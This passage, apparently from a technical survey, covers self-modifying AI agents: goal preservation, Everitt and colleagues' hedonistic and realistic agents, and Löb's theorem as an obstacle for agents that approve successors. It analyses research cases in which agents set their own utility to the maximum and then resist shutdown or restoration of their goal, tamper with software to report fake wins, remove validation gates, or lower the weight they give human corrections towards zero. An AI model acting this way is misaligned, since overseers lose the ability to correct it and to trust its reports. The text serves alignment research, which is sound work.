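Suppose G is "the registers hold the right pair". A helper might act only when it can show both G and B, where B is some requirement of its own, such as "the lights in the room are off". Anything that achieves both G and B achieves G, so the parent can complete its proof and approves the helper. The helper can then approve a successor that pursues G, B and C. After a hundred generations there could be a hundred added requirements, even though every approval was correct.

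If B is impossible, the helper never acts. A parent that also requires proof that the pair will eventually be written would detect this problem. It would not detect a B that is achievable but harmful, such as "the owner's savings are in a different account", because the original goal did not mention savings.

The problem is that G is either met or unmet, so once a plan meets it, nothing else counts for or against that plan. A utility function can do better because it compares amounts.

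Let U be the parent's utility function, and suppose a successor maximises U + B, where B is now a number added to the score. Let a be the available act with the highest expected U, and let b be the act with the highest expected U + B. Then

E[U | b] ≤ E[U | a]

This follows from the choice of a, since no available act has a higher expected U. The two sides are equal only if b is also one of the best acts by U alone, in which case B only breaks ties. Otherwise, adding B leads to a worse choice by the old standard.

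For instance, a helper could earn $20 by writing the right pair immediately, or first spend $3 painting its case blue and end up with $17. If its added term gives a blue case a value of 5, painting scores 17 + 5 = 22 and writing immediately scores 20, so it paints. The parent, which values only the money, would lose $3 by building this helper instead of an equally capable one without the term. It therefore has a reason to leave the term out, though it had none when its only goal was to get the right pair into the registers.

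That reason can be weak. If the only other helper available earns $15, the parent will take the one that likes blue paint and earns $17. A satisficer with a threshold of $15 may take it even when a $20 helper is available. Some additions don't reduce U at all. If U counts only the money from the registers, a helper that also switches off the power in a hospital next door is as good for the parent as one that doesn't, provided that the switching off takes no time or money. Most projects use up something that U values, so most additions will reduce U somewhat, but that reduction reflects only the parent's loss, which can be tiny compared with the harm to everyone else.

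Adding a term to the utility function can even be profitable. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the case of an agent that adds a desire for retribution and reveals this to its rivals. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of taking the $20, so that the agent expects $10. With the new term, the agent would spend $5 punishing a theft, even though this recovers nothing. If the thief can see this and the chance of theft falls to 5%, the agent expects 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 5, or $18.75. The inequality above relies on the assumption that the choice of goal matters only through the successor's own acts, but here it also affects the thief. The agent still approves the change by its old utility function, as it would any other deterrent worth the money.

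### One standard for every agent it builds

The outside device defeats a pair of unequal standards, but a designer can respond by making them equal. One way is to drop R and require only that every act lead to G. Another is to require that every act lead to both G and R, where R now means "my checking routine stays as it is, whatever or whoever might change it". Under this second criterion the agent rejects the device, because it can foresee what the device would do to the routine.

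So the argument supports something weaker than a full outcome standard. It shows that one standard has to cover changes both inside and outside the agent, and that the agent has to consider the later effects of its acts, because a rule that applies only to the immediate act won't cover the device. But the effect can be a fact about a program, and the example doesn't require anybody to value it for its own sake.

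A more ambitious version of the rule would apply to every agent the system builds, wherever it runs: each must check the sum and the product before it writes. Nobody would then have to decide whether the new processor is inside, and the rule would also cover the version of the agent that comes out of the device. Trained networks can comply easily by building only exact copies. Comparing two files of parameters is far simpler than predicting what either network will do, and a copy keeps whatever dispositions the original had, including ones that nobody could locate in the parameters. However, a system limited to exact copies can add more of them or faster hardware but can't become more intelligent.

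The boundary problem returns because the designer now has to define "agent" and "build". A spreadsheet formula that fills in the registers may not be an agent. Paying a stranger to write 3 and 5 isn't building one, and neither is publishing a design that someone else will probably use. If the designer widens the rule to "nothing I do may lead to an unchecked write", these gaps close, but the rule is then mostly about what happens to the registers and is close to "nothing I do may lead to a wrong pair".

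Freezing a routine has the same problem as freezing a goal. A helper can follow the rule and run the check before every write, but with an arithmetic module that computes 3 times 5 as 12. To exclude that helper, the rule has to require that the check gives correct answers and that every part it depends on works correctly.

The rule R also excludes some good designs, such as the helper that solves the quadratic equation correctly and never checks. An agent that cares about the registers will keep finding that such helpers would do well by G. If R is part of the agent's criterion for every act, including deleting R, the agent has no more reason to escape R than to escape G, so the common prediction that it will try to get around the rule is too strong. Its search will instead find the cases that R doesn't cover, because only G counts there.

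The same search will find the mistakes in G. Suppose whoever wrote the payoffs forgot the product and entered $20 for any pair that sums to 8. An agent with a pure outcome standard would approve a helper that writes 3 and 5 on any machine, inside or outside. The clumsy rule about checking both the sum and the product would have stopped the agent from approving it.

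## Which goals and beliefs should score a change

An agent that judges changes by their results needs a utility function to rank the results and a set of beliefs to predict them. Both are part of the agent, so a change can alter either one. A change may score badly under the agent's current goal and well under the goal it would have afterwards, so the agent has to decide which goal to use.

### The case for the current goal

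Omohundro argues that a system should score a change by its current goal, because a system that starts maximising something else will usually do worse at that goal. In his example, an arsonist persuades a book-loving system to adopt the goal of burning books, and the system then destroys the books it used to collect.

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone murdered and is offered a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he expects that taking it would lead to murders, so he refuses it. He might be delighted with the murders after taking the pill, but he doesn't count that in its favour when deciding.

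According to Arbital, an agent will want to keep its goal if it cares about consequences and understands how its own code affects the world. To succeed, it also needs either skill at self-modification or enough caution not to modify itself without that skill. A less skilled agent may have no available improvement that it knows will preserve its goal.

Such an agent might still reasonably risk an upgrade, as the agent in the register example accepted a 1% chance of wrecking its machine. The argument for goal preservation gives it a reason to protect its goal, but a large enough gain can outweigh that reason.

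Omohundro also lists exceptions, which all arise because a utility function is physically stored. One is the commitment to retaliate against thieves. Another is a function that takes up a lot of memory, where the agent could free space by deleting parts it never expects to use. The oddest is a function that rewards the agent for the time that its stored utility function equals zero, which the agent can best satisfy by overwriting the function.

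### Three ways to score one change

Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument. In their model, as in the one Fallenstein and Soares use, each action also determines what the agent will be at the next step. In policy modification, the agent chooses its next policy directly. In utility modification, it chooses its next utility function, and its later version then chooses actions according to that function.

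Let h be the history so far, a the act, and h′ the history after the agent has seen the world's response. The agent has the utility function uₜ and the policy π now, and will have uₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁ after the change. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later utility counts. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of computing the value Q of an act:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]
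- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γ · V(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

V is the value of the rest of the future, calculated in the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores every moment with its current utility function, but predicts its later actions as if the modification would not affect them. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but predicts what its modified version would do.

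Suppose the registers reset overnight, so the agent can earn $20 on each of two days, and it already knows that the right pair is 2 and 6. On the first day it writes the pair and considers adopting a new utility function that assigns $50 to every state of the registers. With that function it would have no reason to write anything on the second day, so assume it leaves the registers alone. Let γ be 0.9.

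| Agent | Keep the old function | Adopt the new one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 | 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95 | Adopt |
| Ignorant | 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 | 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38 | 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 20 | Keep |

If the modified agent would write 3 and 5 on the second day and lose $1,000, the realistic score for adopting the new function drops to $20 − $900, or −$880. The hedonistic and ignorant scores don't change.

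Everitt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns the maximum. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. It may then care only about staying switched on so that nobody can restore the old function, or it may not mind being shut down. An ignorant agent doesn't want to change its goal, but it may damage itself by accident because it sees no harm in doing so. A designer could easily build an ignorant agent by assuming, as in most formal models, that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself.

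### What the realistic agent has to foresee

The main theorem about realistic agents, Theorem 16 in the paper, starts with an agent whose first policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic formula. However the agent later modifies itself, its policy πₜ satisfies

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that the agent actually reaches. Q₁ is the realistic value calculated with the original utility function. In other words, the later version always chooses an act as good, by the original goal, as the one the original policy would have chosen.

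Suppose a proposed replacement would choose a worse act after some observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation at least a small probability, so the replacement has a lower expected value than the current policy, and an optimal agent won't install it. The proof repeats this reasoning for each later version. A later version may still have terrible plans for situations that never come up.

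The theorem requires modification-independence, meaning that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on the modifications themselves. The commitment against thieves violates this assumption because the thief reacts to the new utility function itself.

The theorem also assumes a lot of foresight. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent knows which modification each act will make, and the realistic formula contains πₜ₊₁, the successor's response to everything it might see. Vingean uncertainty, in which an agent can't work out how its successor will respond, doesn't arise here because the original agent already chooses perfectly, so no successor could choose better. The theorem establishes whose goal should score the future, but an agent facing a cleverer successor still needs a way to estimate the result without computing πₜ₊₁.

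Even with this foresight, the agent protects the goal it started with, including any mistakes in it. It also protects that goal only from changes to the agent itself. The realistic chess program won't set its own utility to 1, but the theorem doesn't rule out that the program will tamper with the chess software to make it report wins that never happened.

### Better beliefs look worse in advance

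Theorem 16 allows the goal and the policy to change but takes the agent's beliefs as given. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), shows why beliefs need separate treatment.

Hibbard's agent chooses both its next act and its next policy. It scores a policy by adding current utility to the discounted value of what comes later, weighting possible observations with its prediction model ρ. He proved that an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement will never change it, assuming a constant discount factor and an environment that can't read or write the agent's program. (The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving a benefit, likewise has to justify a new utility function by the present one.) Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proof shows only that *some* optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is also true of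 ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

Read literally, Hibbard's result also seems to imply that an agent would never adopt a more accurate prediction model. His explanation is that the agent can't evaluate a better model using predictions from its old one.

For example, suppose an agent earns $10 a day for correctly guessing whether a lamp will be red or blue. Its current model gives red a probability of 80%. A proposed replacement gives red 30%, so a successor with that model would guess blue. Under the current model, guessing red earns an expected $8 a day and guessing blue earns $2, so the agent rejects the replacement. It would reject it even if the lamp were actually blue on seven days out of ten.

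The evidence for the new model comes from past observations. Suppose the lamp was red on three of the last ten days. Under the old model, that exact sequence has a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2⁷, or about 0.0000066. Under the new model, it has a probability of 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022, roughly 340 times as much. An agent that began with 99% confidence in the old model and 1% in the new one should now have about 77% confidence in the new one.

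Hibbard's rule, which doesn't use utility, is to choose the model q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q), the probability of the history h under q multiplied by the prior probability of q. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), treats this kind of revision as part of the agent's definition, rather than as an act the agent chooses in order to maximise utility.

An agent can still have forward-looking reasons to learn. Suppose it starts out thinking that the two models are equally likely. It then gives red a 55% chance, so always guessing red is worth $5.50 a day. If it expects to find out which model is right, it can expect $8 a day in one case and $7 in the other, or $7.50 on average. So it has a good reason to build a successor that learns, even without knowing what the successor will come to believe. But this calculation works only for models that the agent already gives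 some probability. If it gives the true model a probability of zero, neither its forecasts nor its updating will ever lead it to that model.

An agent may also learn too little because learning can require giving up some utility now. Designers sometimes make an agent occasionally take random actions, in case its beliefs about the world are wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that these actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop taking them. The change is an improvement according to the agent's current beliefs, but it could leave the agent unable to correct them.

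Hibbard finds one way a goal can favour accurate beliefs. If the goal concerns the state of the world, the agent has to track that state to achieve it. In one of his examples, an agent scores 1 whenever its last act matches the current value of a variable, and 0 otherwise. It can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrote its sensor readings, it would lose track of the variable and average 0.5, so it leaves its sensors alone. This reason for leaving them alone disappears if the world is perfectly predictable, because an agent with an accurate model then no longer needs to observe it.

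Scoring beliefs against the record also helps with the edited predictor that made an agent write 3 and 5 while its goal file stayed intact. If the agent had ever written 3 and 5 and then read the registers, that one observation would contradict the edited predictor. But the record can't distinguish between models that agree about everything so far and disagree only about an untried act. A new kind of self-modification is usually untried, so the agent's evaluation of it has to depend largely on prior beliefs.

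### When small errors grow

Real agents don't choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use Everitt and colleagues' model but let the agent fall short in four ways. It may choose slightly suboptimal acts, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too steeply.

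Utility is between 0 and 1 at each step, so the most an agent can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The table shows how much of that each kind of agent could lose in the worst case. The error ε is 0.01 in every row except the last, where the agent discounts by 0.98 instead of the correct factor γ* of 0.99.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Largest possible loss | Example, out of 100 |
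|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The initial policy is up to ε below the best total value | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) at step t | 0.01 at step 1, 1.5 at step 501, 100 from step 918 |
| Utility | Each step's utility is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Beliefs | The probability of any set of next observations is off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Discounting | The agent uses γ when γ* is correct | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵏ = ½ | 42 |

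Only the loss from imperfect choice grows with time, because the agent discounts future reward. A loss of δ at step t reduces the agent's total at step 1 by only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of ε at the start may tolerate a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. For example, an agent that can earn 1 at every step by pressing a button might replace itself with a successor that presses the button for 917 steps and never again. Measured from the start, this reduces the agent's total by slightly less than 0.01, which is within the permitted error. Measured from step 918, the loss is all the reward the agent could still have earned.

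An agent that couldn't modify itself would have to meet the same standard again at step 918, when not pressing the button would far exceed the permitted error. The self-modifying agent met the standard once, then handed over to a successor that doesn't have to meet it. With a γ of 0.9, the same collapse can happen by step 67.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal or slightly wrong beliefs judges every successor by the same wrong standard. It never installs a successor that is worse by that standard, so its successors inherit the error but don't increase it. When ε is zero, the bound for imperfect choice is also zero, and the result reduces to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues.

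Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with imperfect knowledge than for agents that choose imperfectly. This is true of the *extra* danger from self-modification, but imperfect knowledge is not safe in itself. An agent with a 1% error in its beliefs at each step could lose nearly everything from the beginning, whether or not it modifies itself.

These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't predict that a typical agent will decline this quickly. In the model, the agent can make any modification at any time, and nobody can correct the agent. The growing loss also matters only to someone who gives the distant future more weight than the discounted score does. Designers often do, because they may add a discount only to make the calculation manageable.

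The agent can misjudge what its modifications will lead to, as long as its initial policy comes within ε of the best total value. This condition still rules out an agent that could badly misjudge the effects of a rewrite within the next few steps. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that understood its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### Improvements that undermine learning

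Much shorter foresight leads to a different problem. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that makes a change whenever it can prove from its limited data that the change will immediately raise its utility. Such a change may remove the conditions under which the agent can learn from data, a conflict they call the utility-learning tension.

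One of their examples is a learner that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree lets it fit more complicated patterns. With ten examples, a polynomial of degree nine can fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss. On coin-toss labels, the learner would score 100% on its ten examples and 50% on new ones. Each increase in degree may have improved the fit, but the perfect score is not evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

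The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues apply it to the *reachable family*, which contains every predictor the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. Their main theorem is that this family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever distribution the data come from.

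Checking each new version separately isn't enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move among all such families can reach every predictor, and the VC dimension of the whole collection may be infinite.

Wang and colleagues need stronger assumptions to prove that an agent would cross the boundary. Some change that adds capacity without worsening the fit must always be available, and the agent's utility function must directly reward capacity. Without that reward, the polynomial learner would have no reason to go beyond degree nine until it received more data, because its fit would already be perfect. They argue that an agent without the reward could still cross the boundary if nothing limits its capacity, but they don't predict that it will.

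Their remedy sets two conditions for accepting a change. The change must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is a chosen margin. The new version must also belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30%, the best achievable is 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

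A higher K allows more powerful versions but makes the validation gate stricter. The allowance ε is proportional to √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If n is 10,000, δ is 1%, the constant of proportionality is 1 and τ is still two points, the validation error must fall by about 9.6 points when K is 10 and about 22.5 points when K is 100. The gates will therefore reject many real improvements.

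The theorem assumes that the data come independently from one fixed distribution, which is seldom true of an agent acting in the world. It also concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution. Large neural networks often generalise far better than such guarantees predict, and Wang and colleagues don't dispute this. A self-modifying system without a cap might learn well, but nobody could infer that from its validation gains alone.

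The tension in this theorem arises because the agent scores changes by their immediate utility on limited data. An agent that valued its future accuracy would avoid changes that it expected to reduce that accuracy, but it would have to estimate the later losses from the same limited data. A cap on capacity is useful because it gives the agent grounds for trusting such estimates.

The agent also has to leave the gates in place, even though removing them may increase its immediate utility. Wang and colleagues suggest that any change to the gates should have to preserve the cap, or that something outside the agent should enforce the gates. They don't claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which each safeguard needs another to protect it.

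*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a follow-up by the same researchers, extends the worry to learning from human correction. It describes a learner that updates on its task reward and on corrections from people, and that can edit the weight it gives to each. If corrections tend to reduce its reward, the learner may gradually lower their weight towards zero. An agent that judged this edit realistically by its current goal would also approve it, unless that goal gave it some reason to stay correctable.

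## Proving that an unpredictable successor will reach the goal

A realistic agent protects its goal by working out everything that its modified version would do. An agent that builds a cleverer successor can't do this, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed in 2013 that it could instead prove, from the successor's design alone, that whatever the successor does will serve the goal. The proof takes only a few lines, but one of them states that the successor's proofs are always right. By a theorem of mathematical logic, an agent can't prove this about a successor that uses the same proof system.

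### One proof for every act

Let A1 be the parent, A0 its successor, G the goal, and ∅ the harmless default that results if A0 never acts. Both agents take an action only after proving that it leads to G or ∅.

Building A0 is an action, so A1 must first prove that building A0 leads to G or ∅. A1 doesn't know what A0 will do, but it can read A0's code and argue as follows.

1. A0 takes an act only if it has a proof that the act leads to G or ∅.
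2. Whatever A0 proves is true.
3. Therefore every act that A0 takes leads to G or ∅.
4. If A0 takes no act, the result is ∅.
5. Therefore building A0 leads to G or ∅.

A1 can establish line 1 by checking that A0's motors move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. In symbols, line 1 is

∀b (Does(A0, b) → □₀[Does(A0, b) → (G ∨ ∅)])

where □₀[φ] means that A0's system contains a proof of φ. Line 2 is the rule □₀[φ] → φ, which lets A1 take the statement out of the box and reach line 3.

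The argument obeys the Vingean principle, because b appears only under "for every".

Fallenstein and Soares study a similar design with two parts. A "suggester", which may be very clever and not at all trustworthy, proposes an act along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback act. A simple "verifier" checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested act, and otherwise it takes the fallback. The suggester is responsible for making the agent "probably beneficial" and the verifier for making it "almost certainly not destructive", two aims that Fallenstein and Soares take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

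In the register problem, the fallback is to leave both registers at 0. Suppose the suggester proposes writing 2 and 6, with a proof that their sum is 8 and their product is 12. The verifier accepts the proof and the agent earns $20. If the suggester proposes 3 and 5, its proof will contain a mistake, so the verifier rejects it, the registers stay at 0, and the agent loses nothing. Because the verifier checks each proof, nobody has to understand how the suggester finds its pairs.

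### A proof that 3 times 5 is 12

Suppose the parent wants to build a helper with this design, and both use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The parent reads the code and sees that the helper writes a pair only if it has a PA proof that the pair is right. The parent still has to rule out that the helper will write 3 and 5.

The parent can easily prove that 3 times 5 is 15, but it also needs to know that the helper will never find a valid proof that 3 times 5 is 12. If PA contained a contradiction, such a proof would exist, because anything follows from a contradiction. The parent therefore has to prove that PA is consistent, using only PA. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

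Very few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, and the parent has found nothing wrong with the helper. But the parent can't complete line 2 of the argument, so it doesn't build the helper, even though the helper would have been safe.

The helper from earlier sections, which multiplies its numbers before writing them, doesn't have this problem. The parent can prove that the multiplication routine gives correct answers, so it never has to trust a proof it hasn't seen. But this method works only for facts that a finite calculation can settle. If the right pair were the one for which a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, trying numbers would never confirm that, while a short proof might. The claim that a plan will work forever is similar, because it covers infinitely many moments, and so is the claim that a helper's helpers, and all the helpers after them, will behave.

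### Löb's theorem

Gödel's result is a special case of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Levine (2026) states the theorem for PA in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians. For any sentence φ, if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ.

Levine distinguishes between our own claim, made from outside PA, that a proof of φ exists, and the PA sentence □φ, which expresses that claim in the language of arithmetic by encoding proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is about what PA can prove using □φ. Our confidence in PA, however strong, doesn't give PA any new proofs.

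The theorem means that PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. The parent can therefore trust the helper's proof that 2 times 6 is 12 only because it can prove this itself, which makes the helper unnecessary.

To see why the theorem is true, let φ be "3 times 5 is 12" and suppose that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ". PA can express this because numbers can encode sentences as well as proofs.
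2. If L has a proof, PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that L is provable. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of φ. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, PA also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Putting the two together, it proves "if L is provable, then φ".
4. But that is just what L means, so PA has now proved L.
5. Since PA has proved L, it can prove that L is provable. By line 3, φ follows.

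The argument works for any statement φ. An agent that assumes its own proofs are always right can prove that 3 times 5 is 12, and therefore that writing 3 and 5 will earn $20. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, a similar agent can prove that every possible act is at least as good as the fallback.

Some ways around the theorem fail for the same reason. For example, the designer might try to let a parent rely on its successor's proofs, without assuming that they are true, by calling an act "acceptable" if it is safe *or* if the agent can prove that it is acceptable. Then "if the act is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable" is true by definition, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that every act is acceptable, including writing 3 and 5.

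The problem isn't confined to arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the rules about provability that the proof needs:

- If the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.
- If an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half.
- If a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

Many standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same rules, with "known" or "believed" in place of "provable". Those logics become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences like L. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

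Choosing a successor that the parent understands was a good answer to Rice's theorem, but it doesn't help here, since A1 already understands A0's design completely. Moser and colleagues extend their theorem about gates to gates that may use randomness and err up to a third of the time. They also prove that no search can be relied on to return a real improvement whenever the proposals include one. Those results concern systems that must handle any possible proposal, but the Löbian obstacle affects even a parent that considers only one successor, with the same design and proof system as the parent.

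Löb's theorem can also be useful. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove from its opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots will cooperate rather than each waiting for the other. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can prove this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. The proof helps make its own conclusion true because the programs act on it, whereas a proof that 3 times 5 is 12 would not change arithmetic.

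### Successors that get weaker

A parent can still prove that whatever a weaker system proves is true. Let T0 be ordinary set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can complete line 2 for a successor that uses T6, which can then approve one that uses T5. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this allows only seven rewrites before the agents reach T0 and can approve no more successors this way. The Gödel machine, as they describe it, could also approve only successors with weaker theories.

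Starting with a stronger system only delays the last rewrite. A designer could give the first agent a system that trusts Tn for every n, but its successor has to use a particular Tn. If that is T1,000,000, a million rewrites are left. More elaborate infinite hierarchies have the same problem because their levels are numbered by ordinals, which continue the count past infinity, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

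Each step down also reduces what the successor can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts the heads off a tree-shaped monster that may grow many new heads after each cut. The player always wins eventually, however badly they play. PA can prove this for monsters of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. A system with PA's axioms that also accepts whatever PA proves can prove the general result. An agent with that stronger system could approve a plan that works for any monster, but its PA successor could not.

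This may be less of a problem in practice than it sounds. A million rewrites could be more than any system needs, and few plans depend on the difference between T1,000,000 and T999,999. Still, it would be odd for a self-improving agent to use up one of its rewrites every time it replaced a routine with a slightly faster one, when the new version would be no less reliable.

### A chain that never runs out

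If every theory could trust a theory with a *higher* number, the chain wouldn't have to end. Suppose T0 trusts T1, T1 trusts T2, and so on, so that no theory trusts itself. But adding 1 to every index in a T0 proof turns it into a T1 proof. T0 can prove this, so it can prove that T1 proves everything T0 does. Since T0 trusts T1, it then has to trust itself too, and Löb's theorem applies again.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes a repair that adds a condition to each link. An agent using the theory Tn trusts Tn+1 only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the set theory that serves as a foundation for most of mathematics. Each agent in the chain can check this condition by decoding its own n, and can therefore trust its successor. The trick of adding 1 no longer works, because the agents would have to prove that the condition holds for every n. That is the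 same as proving that ZF is consistent, which they can't do.

The drawback is that an agent using T0 can come to the strange belief that ZF is inconsistent. The agent can reason that if ZF is consistent, then all the conditions hold, the trick works, and T0's proofs can be trusted. In that case, if T0 proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is not consistent, that conclusion is true anyway. The agent has therefore proved that if T0 proves ZF inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that ZF is inconsistent.

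If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the agent is wrong, and the mistake could affect what it does. Suppose a helper will search for a contradiction in ZF and write 2 and 6 as soon as it finds one. The agent can prove that this helper will eventually write the right pair, but the helper would search forever.

Replacing ZF in the condition with another theory would not remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about any infinite series of theories that extend PA and each prove the next one sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Every theory in such a series has only "nonstandard models", so it must prove something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

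A chain of theories can avoid false beliefs if each theory trusts the next one about fewer things. Fallenstein found an infinite series of sound theories in which each trusts its successor only about claims that something holds for every time t, where a computer could check each t separately. One such claim is "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". Because the series never runs out, an agent using it can approve rewrites indefinitely.

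To compare plans in this way, Fallenstein and Soares need a utility function that discounts the future. Suppose utility is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. The whole future is then worth at most 10, and everything after the first 50 steps is worth at most about 0.05. If a successor does worse than the fallback, the shortfall will show up after some finite number of steps, because the remaining steps are worth too little to make up for it. "The successor does at least as well as the fallback" therefore becomes a claim about every finite time, which these theories can handle. The claim that a goal will eventually be reached, with no deadline, does not have this form.

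### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's other repair, known as parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use exactly the same theory. It adds a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for a whole number, but the theory doesn't specify which one. The new axiom is

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ − 1])

Here □φ means that this same theory proves φ, and φ[κ − 1] is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. An agent can therefore trust a proof by a successor with the same theory, but only after replacing κ with κ − 1 in the statement proved.

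Suppose a helper will act only if it has proved that no wrong pair will appear in the next κ steps. The parent concludes that no wrong pair will appear in the helper's first κ − 1 steps. Building the helper takes the parent one step, and together these make the κ steps that the parent's own criterion requires. If κ is 0, the parent can conclude nothing from the axiom, but it also has no steps to guarantee. The helper can use the same argument for its own successor, so the guarantee never weakens from one successor to the next.

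The theory's consistency follows by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the new axiom is vacuously true. If the theory is true when κ is some number n, then everything it proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axiom states when κ is n + 1. The theory is therefore true for every value of κ. An observer who follows this reasoning can substitute any number for κ, so if the agent proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, the observer can conclude that it is safe for a million steps.

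The agent can't draw that conclusion itself. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because it would then trust its own proofs about sentences that don't mention κ, and Löb's theorem would apply. It also couldn't guarantee the next 1,000 steps by relying on its successor's proof about κ steps. Since κ doesn't measure anything in the world, it's also unclear what the agent would believe about the world. The repair shows that an agent can approve successors with the same theory without contradicting itself, but κ is not a natural way to think about the future.

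### Dropping one of three principles

An agent can avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by giving up any one of three requirements: satisfying the Vingean principle, satisfying the naturalistic principle, and tiling without its successors getting weaker.

Agents whose successors get weaker give up tiling. To give up the Vingean principle, a parent could ask to see each proof before anyone acts on it. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a version of this, in which the second agent may think but not act and so becomes a theorem-proving assistant. The parent then only has to deal with particular judgements, whereas a parent that releases an independent agent has to affirm in advance every judgement that agent might make. (Weaver's own solution to the easier problem adds a notion of what is "assertible" to arithmetic.)

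For the registers, the assistant would give the parent the pair 2 and 6 with a proof, and the parent would check the proof and write the numbers. This keeps much of the benefit of a clever assistant, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. But the parent has to carry out every action itself, which would be too slow for some tasks and doesn't work if the successor is supposed to replace the parent.

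Amin's proposal that every self-modification should come with a proof has a similar advantage, since a system can check each proof when the modification arrives. The system would face the Löbian obstacle only if it also had to prove that all the modifications it will accept in future are good.

The remaining option is to give up the naturalistic principle and use a split criterion. The agent still has to prove that an ordinary act leads to G or ∅. To build another agent, it only has to prove that the new agent follows this same pair of rules. A1 can prove this by reading A0's code, so it needs line 1 of the original argument but not line 2. The successor can be as strong as the parent, and the chain can go on forever.

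A human observer who believes that the proof system is sound has good reason to trust this chain, because some agent has proved that each ordinary act in it leads to G or ∅. The agents don't need to share that belief. This arrangement seems fairly attractive for a designer who is happy to keep one proof system permanently.

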